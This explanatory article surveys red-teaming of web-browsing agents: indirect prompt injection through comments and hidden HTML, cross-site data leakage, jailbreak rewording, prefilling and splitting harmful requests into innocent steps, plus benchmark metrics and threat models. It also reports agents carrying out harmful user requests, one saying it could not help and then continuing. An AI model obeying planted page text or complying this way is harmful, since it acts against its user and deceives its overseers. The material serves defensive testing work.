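# Red-teaming web-browsing agents: how hostile test suites are designed and why they come before release

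## What is a web-browsing agent, and how can a web page turn it against its user?

A web-browsing agent is a language model that operates a web browser on someone's behalf. The user types a request, such as to find the cheapest train or fill in a registration form, and the agent reads pages, clicks and types until it finishes or gives up. It is often logged in to the user's accounts. Many of the pages it reads contain text written by strangers, such as reviews, comments, emails and advertisements. Anyone who can place text there can try to redirect the agent. Red-teaming means attacking a system, with permission, to find out how it fails. A hostile test suite is a set of tasks, environments and attacks that testers build to make an agent act against its user or others.

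### Agents in use at the end of 2026

Perplexity's Comet is a complete browser with a built-in agent, and Opera sells another, Neon. Google and Microsoft have added agents to their existing browsers. Gemini in Chrome has an Auto Browse mode that fills shopping carts and makes reservations, and Edge has Browse with Copilot, which was still experimental in late November according to Exame's *IA no navegador* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI supply Chrome extensions. Quick Online Tips' *Best AI Agents* (2026) lists Comet as free and Claude in Chrome as part of Anthropic's paid plans. Business Today's *ChatGPT takes on Google Gemini in Chrome with new AI features* reported in October that Google offered Auto Browse only to paying subscribers in India and the United States. Belfiore (2026), in *Sur Chrome, Claude Cowork peut désormais lire et interagir avec vos onglets*, described an August update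 that lets a task begun in a Chrome tab continue on a computer or phone and adds a control meant to limit the kind of attack explained below.

OpenAI launched its own browser, ChatGPT Atlas, in October 2025. The press reported in July 2026 that the company was withdrawing it, and OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* confirms that it no longer receives updates. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs* dates the shutdown to 9 August 2026. SC Media, covering attacks that the security firm Zenity had shown on Atlas and four other products, called the browser "vulnerability-plagued" and said it had lasted 20 months, about twice as long as it did. BGR's *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser* reported the explanation from James Sun of OpenAI's browser team, who said that getting people to change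 browsers had proved harder than adding features to the one they already used. OpenAI did not give security as the reason.

The agent has moved to OpenAI's Chrome extension, which can now control tabs and act on sites where the user has signed in. The Chrome Web Store lists about 7 million users for the extension. Several studies from the first half of 2026 tested Atlas, which is now discontinued, so their scores may not apply to the extension.

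### The agent's loop

However it is packaged, a web-browsing agent repeats the same short cycle. Ordinary program code, which Iqbal (2026) calls the harness in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, gives the language model the user's goal and an observation of the current page. The model returns an action, and the harness carries it out in the browser. The page changes, and the harness sends the model a new observation. The cycle ends when the model signals that the task is complete or when the harness stops it after a fixed number of steps.

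An observation may be text taken from the page's HTML, the markup from which the browser builds the page, or the accessibility tree, an outline of headings, links and buttons that browsers produce for screen readers and similar aids. It may also be a screenshot, which some agents combine with text. The form of the observation determines how the model specifies where to act. With text, the harness attaches an identifier to each element, and the model replies with an action and an identifier, such as a click on element 1582. With a screenshot, the model gives the coordinates of where to click or type.

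The agent also keeps a step-by-step record of the user's instructions, its observations and its responses. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this record the interaction history. An agent needs it to compare prices, for example. But it also means that whatever the agent read on one site may still be in the model's input when the agent reaches the next.

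### A comment that changes a setting

As a simple, harmless example, suppose a user is logged in to a hobby forum and asks an agent to summarise a long thread about bicycle lamps. A stranger has posted a comment in the thread asking any AI assistant reading it to switch the account's display from light to dark.

The agent opens the thread, and the harness turns the page into text, including the opening post, the comments, the reply button and the link to the account settings. The stranger's comment arrives in the same form as everything around it. If the model simply writes the summary, the attack has failed. But if the comment leads the model to change the display setting, its next action is to click the settings link, and the harness performs that click as it would any other. On the settings page, the model selects the display switch and the harness clicks it. The forum's server receives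 a request from a logged-in account, just as it would if the user had clicked by hand. The agent then returns to the thread and writes a good summary, but the user's display has been switched to dark.

This is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to redirect an agent by placing instructions in content it reads. It is indirect because the attacker has no access to the agent and works only through the page. The comment box was the injection point, the place where the attacker can put content. A product review, an email or a calendar invitation can work equally well.

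The stranger didn't need a password or a flaw in the forum's code. Websites have long removed markup from what people submit, to stop visitors from posting executable scripts. Plain text passes that filter, as Iqbal points out, because it contains nothing to execute. The comment can change someone's settings only through an agent that has access to them.

### Why there is no firm boundary between instructions and data

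The obvious remedy would be to tell the model which text is instructions and which is data. Programmers solved a similar problem with databases in roughly that way. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field meant for something else, such as a surname, and a poorly written program runs it. The solution was to pass the query and the surname separately, so that the database can never treat the surname as a command.

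David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that current language models have no built-in separation between instructions and other text. A model receives one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts the next one. The developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's comment on a web page are all tokens in that sequence. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation traces the weakness to the same design in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which notes that today's agents generally have to combine trusted instructions and outside material in a single input.

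Developers try to separate instructions from data by marking web content as data, training models to give the user's request priority over it, and running detectors that look for injected instructions. These measures can lower the attacker's chances. David C objects that they impose a distinction that the model's underlying mechanism does not contain, so a determined attacker can keep rephrasing until something works. This seems right about the model itself, but code outside the model can still limit what a misled model can do.

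The harm a successful injection can do depends on what the agent can reach. David C borrows an old term from computer security, the "confused deputy", for a program that is tricked into using its privileges by someone who has fewer. On this view, the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools, which is a great deal if the user's browser is signed in to email, a bank and an employer's systems. The mechanism in the forum example would be the same if the injected request were to forward a private message instead of changing a display setting.

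Many of the browser's own protections do little here because their designers assumed a person would be using the browser. *MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) includes user warnings, CAPTCHAs and session-based trust among the defences that rely on human judgement and attention. An agent can do damage without breaking any of them, through a series of clicks that the site permits but the user never intended.

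### Carrying data from one site to another

The same-origin policy is the browser rule that lets a script on a web page read data from the page's own origin but not directly from any other. Two pages share an origin only if their scheme (http or https), host name and port number all match. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, a University of Washington study of seven agentic browsers, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) give the example of a malicious page open in one tab and a bank's page open in the next. The malicious page cannot read the bank's page or its cookies. Loading the bank's page in a frame inside the malicious one does not normally help the attacker either.

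The policy restricts scripts. It doesn't stop a person from copying a figure from one tab into another, since that person has authorised the transfer. An agent fits neither case well because it is automatic like a script but reads and types like a person. Crossing between sites is also part of its job. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, gives the example of an agent that collects ingredients on one site and fills a shopping cart on another. A bank balance can therefore remain in the agent's interaction history when it moves to a second site, where a planted instruction can lead it to type the balance. The browser has nothing to block because no script has crossed the boundary. Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that in several products the policy is now only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

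Wang and colleagues measured how often data leaks this way. They built imitations of ten kinds of private page, including banking, email and insurance, and five kinds of page where leaked data could end up, such as Reddit, GitHub and Google Forms. The agent first did a routine task on a private page, then another on a page of the second type, where the researchers had planted an instruction. They counted a violation only if the agent wrote exactly the targeted data into the second page. All five browsers they tested leaked data in a substantial share of runs.

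Wang and colleagues also tested a case with no attacker. They embedded a private page from another origin in a frame and asked the agent to summarise the whole page into a text box. BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, copied the framed data into the box every time. A leak was very likely in this set-up because the user had asked for everything visible, and they say the rate is specific to it. They saw no leaks when the agent visited the two pages in turn, with no planted text.

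### The whole configuration is what gets tested

The same experiment shows that the leak rate depends on the agent software as well as the model. With GPT-5.4-mini as the model and hand-written attacks, an older research agent called SeeAct leaked data in more than 80% of runs for 32 of the 50 pairs of page types. BrowserOS, with the same model, exceeded 80% for 21 pairs. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger built-in protection may explain the difference, and mention that BrowserOS has a system prompt warning the model about injection. Switching BrowserOS from GPT-5.4-mini to GPT-5.4 reduced the leak rate for insurance data from 76% to 7% when the destination was the imitation Reddit, but the rate rose from 98% to 100% when it was a Google Form.

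A tester therefore has to specify the configuration: the model, its prompt, its view of the page, the actions it may take, the step limit and the safeguards around the model. Any of these could determine whether the attack in the forum case succeeds. If the stranger had hidden the comment from human readers, an agent working from screenshots might never encounter it, while an agent reading the HTML could. An agent without permission to click cannot change a setting. A limit of two or three steps might stop the attack halfway, regardless of how well the model resists persuasion.

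Each safeguard needs the same scrutiny. Parker describes several that Google designed for Chrome. A second model receives a description of each proposed action, but not the page's unfiltered content, and can veto the action. Other code restricts which origins the agent can interact with. A classifier checks pages for injected instructions, and the agent is supposed to get the user's approval before payments, messages and other consequential steps. The restriction on origins would not help in the forum case, because the comment and the setting are on the same site. The second model is more likely to stop the attack, because the user asked for a summary, which doesn't require changing the display. The user would see a confirmation prompt only if Chrome treats changing a display setting as consequential.

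Iqbal's own system, INTACT, shows how much the code around the model can matter. It gives the model one page element at a time, so that the text of one element cannot steer the decision about another. Iqbal planted attacks in 1,091 captured web pages. The share that got through was 73.1% with a conventional planner and 12.8% with INTACT's planner, where the successful attacks got no further than a request for the user's consent.

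### From the example to a test

Turning the forum story into a test requires defining the attacker in advance and deciding how to count successful attacks. A threat model describes who the attacker is, what they know, what they can change and what they want. Here, the attacker would be a stranger who can post a comment, knows nothing about the agent's internals and wants the display changed. A verifier is a program that checks the state of the test site to determine whether the agent reached a goal. Here, it would check the account's display setting, because the summary reads the same whether or not the attack worked.

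The attack success rate is the share of attacks that reach the attacker's goal, and it means little unless the reader knows what counts as one attack. CAISI's basic unit is the hijacking scenario, which pairs one legitimate task with one malicious task. If a tester runs each scenario several times and counts it as a success when any run succeeds, the rate can be far higher than if each run were counted separately.

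## How does a hostile test suite differ from a capability benchmark?

A capability benchmark measures how often an agent completes what its user asked for when nobody interferes. A hostile test suite can use the same websites, tasks and checking programs, but it adds an attacker who wants the agent to do something else. The attacker changes which cases matter and what a good score means. The attack success rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how well the agent does ordinary work.

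### The benchmarks that hostile suites build on

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built working imitations of an online shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a shop's administration pages for *WebArena*. They hosted the sites themselves because live websites change and challenge bots with CAPTCHAs, so two agents tested a month apart would not face the same test. The 812 tasks include finding out when the user last bought shampoo and posting a question to the forum. For tasks that change a site, a verifier inspects the site's database or pages, so any route to the right result counts. The best agent at the time, which used GPT-4, completed 14.41% of the tasks, compared with 78.24% for people.

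*VisualWebArena* (Koh, Lo and colleagues, 2024) keeps WebArena's shop and forum, adds a classified ads site, and contains 910 tasks that require an agent to understand images, which WebArena's tasks rarely did. The best agent scored 16.4%, compared with 88.7% for people. In 46 of the tasks, the user wants something impossible, and the agent succeeds by stopping and explaining why the request can't be met.

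Before BrowserGym, each benchmark came with its own code for running agents, which made comparisons slow and unreliable. BrowserGym, introduced with a benchmark of office tasks in *WorkArena* (2024), supplies a common interface. Every agent receives observations in the same format (page structure, accessibility tree, screenshot, open tabs, any error from the last action) and chooses from the same kinds of action. Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues used it to run six models on six benchmarks in *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024).

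Those early scores are out of date. The newest benchmark in the line, *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026), is much broader. It has 300 tasks on 20 self-hosted applications, and some tasks require the agent to listen to audio or watch video. The two best configurations, GPT 6.1 Sol running in Codex and Claude Opus 5.5 running in Claude Code, each completed 62.3% of the tasks. None of these scores measures how an agent behaves when a page contains a planted instruction. *WebArena-Pro* mentions prompt injection only as a possible future use of its sites.

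### Adding an attacker

A benchmark task has a user's goal, a starting state and a verifier. REEF, the hostile suite in *ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), pairs each such task with an attack plan. The plan specifies the attacker's goal, what the planted content contains, and where and when it appears. A second verifier checks whether the attacker's change took effect. This verifier must return false before the run starts, so that a change left over from an earlier attack isn't counted as a new success. REEF's nine websites come from AutoWebWorld, a separate project that generates resettable test sites, and the agents under test run on VisualWebArena's agent code.

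Other researchers reuse more of the original benchmark. AI Alliance's *DoomArena* describes a wrapper, developed at ServiceNow Research, that inserts attacks into an existing environment without altering the underlying benchmark. Its developers used it to put malicious banners and pop-ups into WebArena's forum tasks, and they score the attacks separately from the tasks. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) takes only the observation and action formats from BrowserGym. Its browser keeps saved passwords, cookies and history from one trial to the next so that it looks as if someone has used it for a long time, and this data also gives an attacker something to steal. WebArena-Pro, by contrast, resets each site so that one task cannot affect another.

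In *MetaPI*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) automate the conversion of capability benchmarks into security tests. Their software records an agent doing a benchmark task without interference, finds text the agent encountered that an outsider could have written, and generates an attacker's goal and a test of whether it was met. From 150 tasks, it produced 183 usable attacks covering 107 of the tasks. The three benchmarks they converted involve personal apps, customer service and command lines, so the results do not measure browser agents directly. They justify conversion by arguing that capability benchmarks develop faster than security tests. One of the three, Terminal-Bench, had two major new versions in July and August 2026.

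### Average and worst case

Benchmark designers want their tasks to resemble what people ask for. Zhou and colleagues chose WebArena's types of site after going through about 200 examples from their own browser histories. If the tasks are representative, a buyer can use the average score to estimate how well the agent will serve a typical user.

An attacker who knows how an agent behaves will choose the attack it is most likely to follow, so the attacker's chance of success is the agent's maximum over the test suite rather than the mean shown on a leaderboard. Suppose a suite contains 20 attacks. Agent A follows each of them with probability 0.10, so its mean is 10%. Agent B always follows one particular attack and never follows the other 19, so its mean is 1/20, or 5%. B looks twice as safe on the leaderboard, but an attacker who knows how both agents behave and has one attempt succeeds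 10% of the time against A and 100% of the time against B.

Anyone can install a copy of a commercial browser agent and try attacks on it in private, so the mean, which suits an attacker who must choose blindly, is a poor figure to use. A also fares worse against repeated attempts. The mean also doesn't show that B may be easier to fix. B's weakness is concentrated in a single place, so a developer who finds the one successful attack may be able to repair the fault behind it, whereas A has no single fault to repair.

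Averages also mix attacks that do very different amounts of harm. CAISI measured five malicious tasks, which had an average success rate of 57%. One was to send a harmless email to a stranger. Another was to download and run a malicious program, which had a high success rate and serious consequences. Stealing a large amount of the user's data succeeded less often, but CAISI argues that a low rate is no reason to disregard such a harmful attack. An agent could lower its average by resisting the harmless email more often while remaining just as likely to run the program.

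### What a good score establishes

If a benchmark's verifier finds that the agent placed the right order, then the agent can place that order, at least sometimes. A low attack score shows only that the attacks the testers tried usually failed. Another attack may still work, however many they tried.

*BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks, first with the original injections and then with a search that made up to 64 attempts per task, revising the attack in response to the agent. The original injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the agent. The search succeeded at least once on 30.66% to 95.41% of tasks. Some of that increase may come from the extra attempts alone, since an agent can respond differently to the same text on different runs.

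The search also changed the agents' ranking. The original injections succeeded least often against GPT-5.5, at 0.49%, compared with 2.05% against Sonnet 5. After the search, the attacker had succeeded on 65.23% of tasks against GPT-5.5 and 30.66% against Sonnet 5. A buyer who compared the two on the fixed injections would have chosen the agent that did worse against a persistent attacker.

### How the two kinds of test age

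A capability benchmark stops separating agents when they can do nearly all of its tasks. This is easy to see because the scores bunch near the top. Designers respond with harder tasks. Kerboua and colleagues, for example, ran an agent on each candidate task for WebArena-Pro and discarded those it solved on the first attempt. A benchmark that no longer separates agents still shows that they can do its tasks.

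An attack set becomes less informative as developers train models against it or tune their defences to it. The attack success rate falls towards zero and stays there, but nobody can tell from that score alone whether the agent resists a whole class of attack or has only learned to recognise particular wordings.

Jackson and Khan, writing for the Vector Institute, call the general problem test contamination. Once a team edits an agent to fix the specific cases it failed, those cases measure memorisation. They advise using one set of tests for development and withholding another for final measurement. This helps only partly with attacks, because withheld attacks from the same source tend to resemble the ones the developers have seen, and a real attacker can use something quite different.

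CAISI saw this with an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024 and now long superseded. The model resisted previously tested attacks much better than its predecessor. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the user tasks to develop new attacks against it and tested those attacks on others. The strongest older attack succeeded in 11% of scenarios, and the strongest new one in 81%.

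The same thing can happen to defences. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) warned in *AgentDojo*, which introduced a set of injection tests, that it is extremely easy to build a defence that stops any specific attack, so they designed the set to let other researchers add attacks. Researchers later reported attack success rates near zero on AgentDojo for several defences, with little loss of ordinary performance. Wang and colleagues tested three of these defences in MetaPI, using tasks from the AppWorld benchmark and attacks refined over up to 12 rounds. The attacks succeeded 22.9% of the time against DRIFT and 35.4% against both MELON and PromptArmor, compared with 50.0% without any defence. The defences still helped, but far less than their earlier scores suggested. Because Wang and colleagues changed the tasks as well as the attacks, the comparison does not show how much of the gap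 comes from tuning to AgentDojo.

### AgentDojo's three numbers

The practice of reporting three numbers together goes back to AgentDojo. Its agents call functions, such as one that reads an inbox, rather than operate a browser, but the method applies directly to browsing agents. Each of its four environments (an office workspace, Slack, travel booking and banking) has a list of user tasks and a list of attacker tasks. Debenedetti and colleagues paired every user task with every attacker task in the same environment. The workspace, for instance, has 40 user tasks and 6 attacker tasks, which makes 240 pairs. The four environments together have 97 user tasks and 629 pairs.

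The benign success rate is the share of user tasks that the agent completes without an attack. The success rate under attack is the share of pairs, each combining a user task with an attacker's task, in which the agent still completes the user's task. Debenedetti and colleagues count a pair as a success only if the agent also avoids harmful side effects. The attack success rate is the share of pairs in which the agent carries out the attacker's task. Programs calculate all three rates by checking the final state of the environment and the agent's output. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

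Their 2024 results, from models that are now history, show what the combination adds:

| Model | Benign success | Success under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ | 25.4% | 25.1% | 1.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 33.9% | 34.7% | 8.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.6% | 52.5% | 11.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.2% | 51.2% | 33.9% |
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 50.1% | 47.7% |

Command R+ is by far the safest model in the table when judged only by attack success rate, but it is also the least useful, failing three-quarters of the tasks users set it.

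In a hostile test suite that reports only attack success, an agent that refuses every request gets a perfect score, because its attack success rate is zero. So does an agent that crashes on opening the browser. Capability benchmarks do not have this problem. An agent that declared every task in VisualWebArena impossible could score about 5% at most, from the 46 tasks that really are impossible. A hostile suite can detect such agents by also reporting the benign success rate.

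The success rate under attack reveals a different kind of failure. An agent that abandons its work whenever it notices suspicious text may have a high benign success rate and a very low attack success rate, but anyone who can post a comment can stop it from working. Huang and colleagues found a substantial loss of this general kind. Across eight agents, their attacks achieved the attacker's goal in 20.36% of runs, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 61.9% to 44.4%. One of their five attack types alters the user's own instruction, so planted web content does not account for all of the loss.

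A real defence can perform much like an agent that refuses everything. Wang and colleagues tested CaMeL, a defence that works through the software around the model. On the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench, it cut the attack success rate from 44.4% to zero, but the agent's score on ordinary tasks also fell to zero, from 82.2%. On AppWorld, the attack success rate was also zero, and the ordinary-task score fell from 82.5% to 33.7%. They caution that problems delivering the attack text to CaMeL also affected its results, so the zero attack success rates are weaker evidence than they appear.

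### When incompetence looks like safety

Command R+ illustrates what might be called the capability confound. To harm the user, an agent has to accept the planted instruction and then carry it out. Debenedetti and colleagues observed that weak models often failed at the attacker's task even after the injection had redirected them. In the forum example, an agent might accept the stranger's request to change the display but fail to find the settings page. The verifier would record a failed attack, just as it would if the agent had ignored the comment.

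An agent can have a low attack success rate because it resists attacks or because it fails to complete them. The rate is *f* × *c*, where *f* is the share of attacks that the agent starts to follow and *c* is the share of those that it completes. If Agent C starts to follow 80% of attacks and completes 10% of those, while Agent D starts to follow 10% and completes 80%, both have an attack success rate of 8%. Now suppose that C's developer installs a more competent model that still starts to follow 80% of attacks but completes 80% of those. C's attack success rate rises to 64%, although the agent is no easier to mislead.

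In AgentDojo's results, more capable models tended to be easier to attack. Ability did not fully explain this, since Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o had similar benign success rates but very different attack success rates. The tendency also has not held consistently. When Wang and colleagues compared newer models on AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 resisted attacks better than the other models tested, although attacks still succeeded more than 20% of the time against each of the three.

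Testers can separate resistance from incompetence by examining the attacks that failed. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) does this for web agents and reports that some agents refused. Most of the other failures came from the agents' limited abilities: they repeated a useless action until time ran out, got stuck on an unresponsive interface, or picked the wrong element on the page. Only the refusals are evidence of resistance. Huang and colleagues record an earlier step, whether the agent clicked the planted button or link, and the hostile suite WASP also distinguishes being hijacked from completing the harm.

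Another check is to give the agent the attacker's task openly. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo can run each malicious task on its own, as if the user had requested it. If an agent cannot switch the forum's display when its user asks, its failure to do so for an attacker is not evidence of safety. An agent may refuse a plainly harmful request even from its user, so testing a harmless version of the same action, such as sending an ordinary message to a test account, would show whether it has the ability.

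With that information, a tester can also report the attack success rate for only those attacks whose goal the agent is able to complete. Suppose an agent faces 100 scenarios, can perform the attacker's action in 20 of them, and does so under attack in 8. Its overall rate is 8%, and its rate within its ability is 40%. The overall rate describes the agent's current danger, since an agent that cannot make a bank transfer cannot be tricked into making one. The 40% rate is a better warning of what may happen after the next model upgrade, but it is based on only 20 scenarios, and a more capable agent's rate would cover a larger and probably harder set. The tester should therefore publish the counts along with both percentages.

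## Who is the attacker, and what may the attacker control?

An attack success rate measures success for a particular attacker. In the forum example, the attacker was a stranger who could post a comment. The forum's owner could change the same display setting in the site's database without an agent, and the user could ask for the change. A threat model specifies which of these people the testers assume is the attacker. Two suites with different threat models can produce very different scores for the same agent, and both can be correct.

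### A malicious user

The simplest attacker to simulate is a user who asks the agent to do something harmful. The web pages contain nothing hostile, and the test measures whether the agent refuses. Developers train language models to refuse such requests in conversation. Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*, tested whether that training still works when the same model operates a browser.

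Their suite, BrowserART, contains 100 harmful behaviours. Of these, 47 require the agent to write and spread harmful content, and 53 require it to take a harmful action, such as registering an account under a false identity or repeatedly clicking an advertisement to commit fraud. Each behaviour has a counterpart worded for a chatbot. When the researchers asked without trickery, GPT-4o went along with 12% of the requests as a chatbot and 74% as a browser agent. The other seven models, all from 2024 and now superseded, attempted between 10% and 67% in the browser.

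The length of an agent's input does not explain why agents refuse less often than chatbots. When Kumar and colleagues put about 25,000 tokens of a Wikipedia page before the chat requests, only Gemini 1.5 became noticeably more compliant. Giving the chatbots dummy tools for sending emails and posting messages also made little difference. The researchers suspect that refusal training included too few examples of models working as agents. In some runs the agent wrote that it could not help and then carried on, so a tester who searched the transcripts for apologies would have recorded these failures as refusals.

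The score also depends on which inputs the malicious user controls. Kumar and colleagues tried each request directly and then, if the agent refused, with four kinds of rewording. At least one of the five versions worked for 41% of the behaviours with Claude 3 Opus and 75% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An earlier version of the paper, *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents* (2024), also describes prefilling, in which the attacker writes the beginning of the model's reply. Prefilling raised the rates to as much as 90% and 99%. They left it out of their main results because in their threat model the attacker can change only the user's message. This is the right choice for an attacker typing into a finished product. A developer building an agent on Anthropic's programming interface could use prefilling at the time, so the higher figures apply to that attacker.

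BrowserART counts attempts at harm, whether or not the agent finishes. *SafeArena* (Tur, Meade and colleagues, 2025) also measures completion. It contains 250 harmful tasks covering misinformation, illegal activity, harassment, cybercrime and social bias, on four sites adapted from WebArena. Each harmful task has a safe counterpart that requires similar skills, such as sending a shop's owner a thank-you note instead of a threat.

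Tur and colleagues use the pairs to correct for ability, and call the result the normalized safety score. It is the share of an agent's completed safe tasks for which it does not also complete the harmful twin. An agent that completes 100 safe tasks and 40 of their twins scores 60%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 55.0%, and the other four agents scored between 21.5% and 35.7%. The correction is incomplete, because an agent can complete the safe task but attempt the harmful one and fail. Llama 3.2 scored slightly better than GPT-4o, 34.0% to 31.7%, although it refused only 11.4% of harmful tasks and GPT-4o refused 31.4%.

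Tur and colleagues give two figures for the share of harmful tasks that GPT-4o completed, 34.7% and 22.8%. The higher figure probably covers only the 150 tasks that people wrote without a model's help, because 52 out of 150 is 34.7% and no whole number of tasks out of the full 250 gives that percentage. GPT-4o attempted or completed 68.7%, close to its 74% in BrowserART, so the two suites roughly agree when both count attempts.

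A malicious user can also split a request into steps that each look innocent. Tur and colleagues took 49 tasks that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had refused and gave a person three tries at each. The person succeeded on all 49, in an average of 1.26 tries.

### A stranger who can post on an honest site

In the situation closest to the forum example, the user and the site are both honest, and the attacker is a member of the public with an account. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) simulates this attacker on copies of Gmail, Google Calendar, Amazon, LinkedIn, DoorDash and Upwork. The attacker writes in a field that users can edit, such as the location of a calendar event.

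TRAP has 18 ordinary tasks, three for each site. Each injection combines one of seven principles for persuading people with one of five techniques known to work on language models. The principles include appeals to authority and to what everyone else does. That gives 18 × 7 × 5 = 630 combinations. An attack succeeds if the agent clicks the planted button or link, which takes it to a site the attacker controls.

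| Model | Ordinary tasks completed, no attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67% | 43% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22% | 17% |

Attacks succeeded in 948 of 3,780 runs, an average of 25%. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have replaced them. Llama's 17% is weak evidence of resistance because it could do so few of the ordinary tasks.

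Small changes to the interface can greatly affect how often an attack succeeds, and this finding should be of lasting interest. Korgul and colleagues ran the same 35 injections on one email task, once with a button and once with a link. Claude 3.7 Sonnet clicked the button 46% of the time and the link 6%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash clicked the button 66% of the time and the link 9%. A tester who used only links would have judged Claude fairly safe on this task.

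The injection's position mattered as much. On the LinkedIn copy, the agent had to find out where a job candidate was allowed to work. Averaged over three open-source models, injections succeeded 4% of the time in a random post and 52% of the time in the candidate's About section. On the real site, only the candidate can edit that section, so the 52% figure applies to an attacker who is the candidate, not to anyone with an account.

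TRAP's average probably also overstates what a stranger could achieve on sites that allow only plain text and links. Buttons account for 77.5% of TRAP's successful attacks, and a stranger can't add a working button where a site strips markup from posts.

### The owner of a page

*AdvAgent* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) gives the attacker much more control. The attacker can edit a page's HTML as long as the page looks the same to a human visitor, and hides the injection in attributes that the browser does not display. The attacker aims to change one detail of what the agent does. On a trading site, for instance, the agent still fills in the order form but buys Nvidia shares when the user asked for Microsoft.

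Xu and colleagues trained a language model to write the injections. They first had a general-purpose model draft many candidates, tried them on the agent and sorted them into successes and failures. They trained the attacking model to imitate the successes, then trained it further on both groups to favour wording that had worked. Against SeeAct running on GPT-4V, the attack succeeded on 97.5% of 440 tasks. Defences that add warnings to the agent's prompt left the success rate above 88.8%.

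Xu and colleagues suggest that a malicious developer at the site could edit the page this way, or that the edit could come from a contaminated software library that an honest developer has installed. Either attacker could often do the same harm more directly. A developer who controls the broker's order form, for example, can make it submit an order for Nvidia whatever the customer enters, which would work on human customers too and requires no hijacked agent. Testers should give the attacker no more power than the scenario supplies, and then check that someone with that power would still need the agent. The 97.5% figure may be a fair measure of how readily SeeAct follows hidden text, but it is a poor estimate of the extra danger that agents create on a dishonest broker's site.

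The objection doesn't apply to every hidden injection. A site might let sellers attach a text description to a product photo, and most visitors never see that description. Such a seller can hide text from people but can't change the checkout, so hijacking an agent would let the seller do something they couldn't do already.

A page's owner also gains from hijacking an agent when the target is on another site. A shop, for example, controls its own checkout but not its customers' email. An advertiser controls even less. If its advertisement is in a frame from another site, the same-origin policy normally stops the advertisement from reading the surrounding page. An agent that reads both the page and the advertisement can send the page's contents to the advertiser. A realistic suite for hostile pages and advertisements would therefore put the attacker's goal on a different site from the attacker's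 text.

### A page that misleads without giving commands

TRAP mixes persuasion with commands, so it can't isolate the effect of persuasion. Research on dark patterns comes closer to doing so. Dark patterns are page designs that manipulate visitors into choices they did not intend, such as a large button that starts a paid subscription beside a tiny one that declines it. A site's owner can use them without hiding text or breaking into anything.

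For *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025), Ersoy, Lee and colleagues built four sites (a shop, a health portal, a streaming service and a news site) with 14 dark patterns that testers can switch on and off. In one pattern, the shop adds a warranty to the cart along with the product, and the agent fails if it completes the purchase without removing the warranty. The software logs every click and keystroke and checks the log against conditions set in advance, so the result does not depend on a language model's judgement.

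Ersoy and colleagues tested six agents with three models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When a site had one dark pattern, the agents fell for it 41% of the time on average, and the agents that were best at ordinary tasks were the most susceptible. Some patterns that failed alone worked in combination with others. Even step-by-step instructions in the prompt for avoiding a particular pattern reduced susceptibility by only about 32% on average.

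The rule about power doesn't exclude this case, even though the shop's owner controls the checkout. Charging for a warranty nobody accepted would be plain fraud, so the owner needs the agent to click and complete an order that gives at least the appearance of consent.

People fall for these designs too. *SusBench* (Guo, 2025) inserted nine types of dark pattern into 55 real consumer websites and compared agents with 29 human participants. Both were particularly susceptible to preselected options, trick wording and hidden information, and both resisted more obvious designs. Testers should therefore report how often people fail on the same page. If an agent accepts a preselected option about as often as its user would have, the user is not much worse off on that page for using the agent. But an agent that shops unsupervised may give the user no chance to notice.

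### What the attacker knows

Two attackers who can post in the same comment box may know different things about the user's task, the model, and how the agent responds to their attempts.

Korgul and colleagues tested whether knowing the user's task helps an attacker. They changed up to 20% of an injection's wording so that it referred to that task. The average success rate rose from 3.3% to 18.6% on a calendar task. On a food-delivery task it rose from 6.7% to 16.7%, although GPT-5 stayed at zero and DeepSeek-R1 became slightly less likely to click. The samples are small, with 35 injections per model and task. Assuming that an attacker knows the task is often reasonable, since anyone who sends a calendar invitation can guess that the recipient will ask an agent about the event.

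An attacker may not need to know which model the agent uses. Of the injections that worked on GPT-5, an average of 82.5% also worked on each of the other five models. For injections that worked on DeepSeek-R1, the figure was 39.1%. An attacker who doesn't know the target could therefore develop attacks on the most resistant model available and expect many of them to work on others. Only 80 injections worked on GPT-5, however, so the 82.5% figure comes from a small sample.

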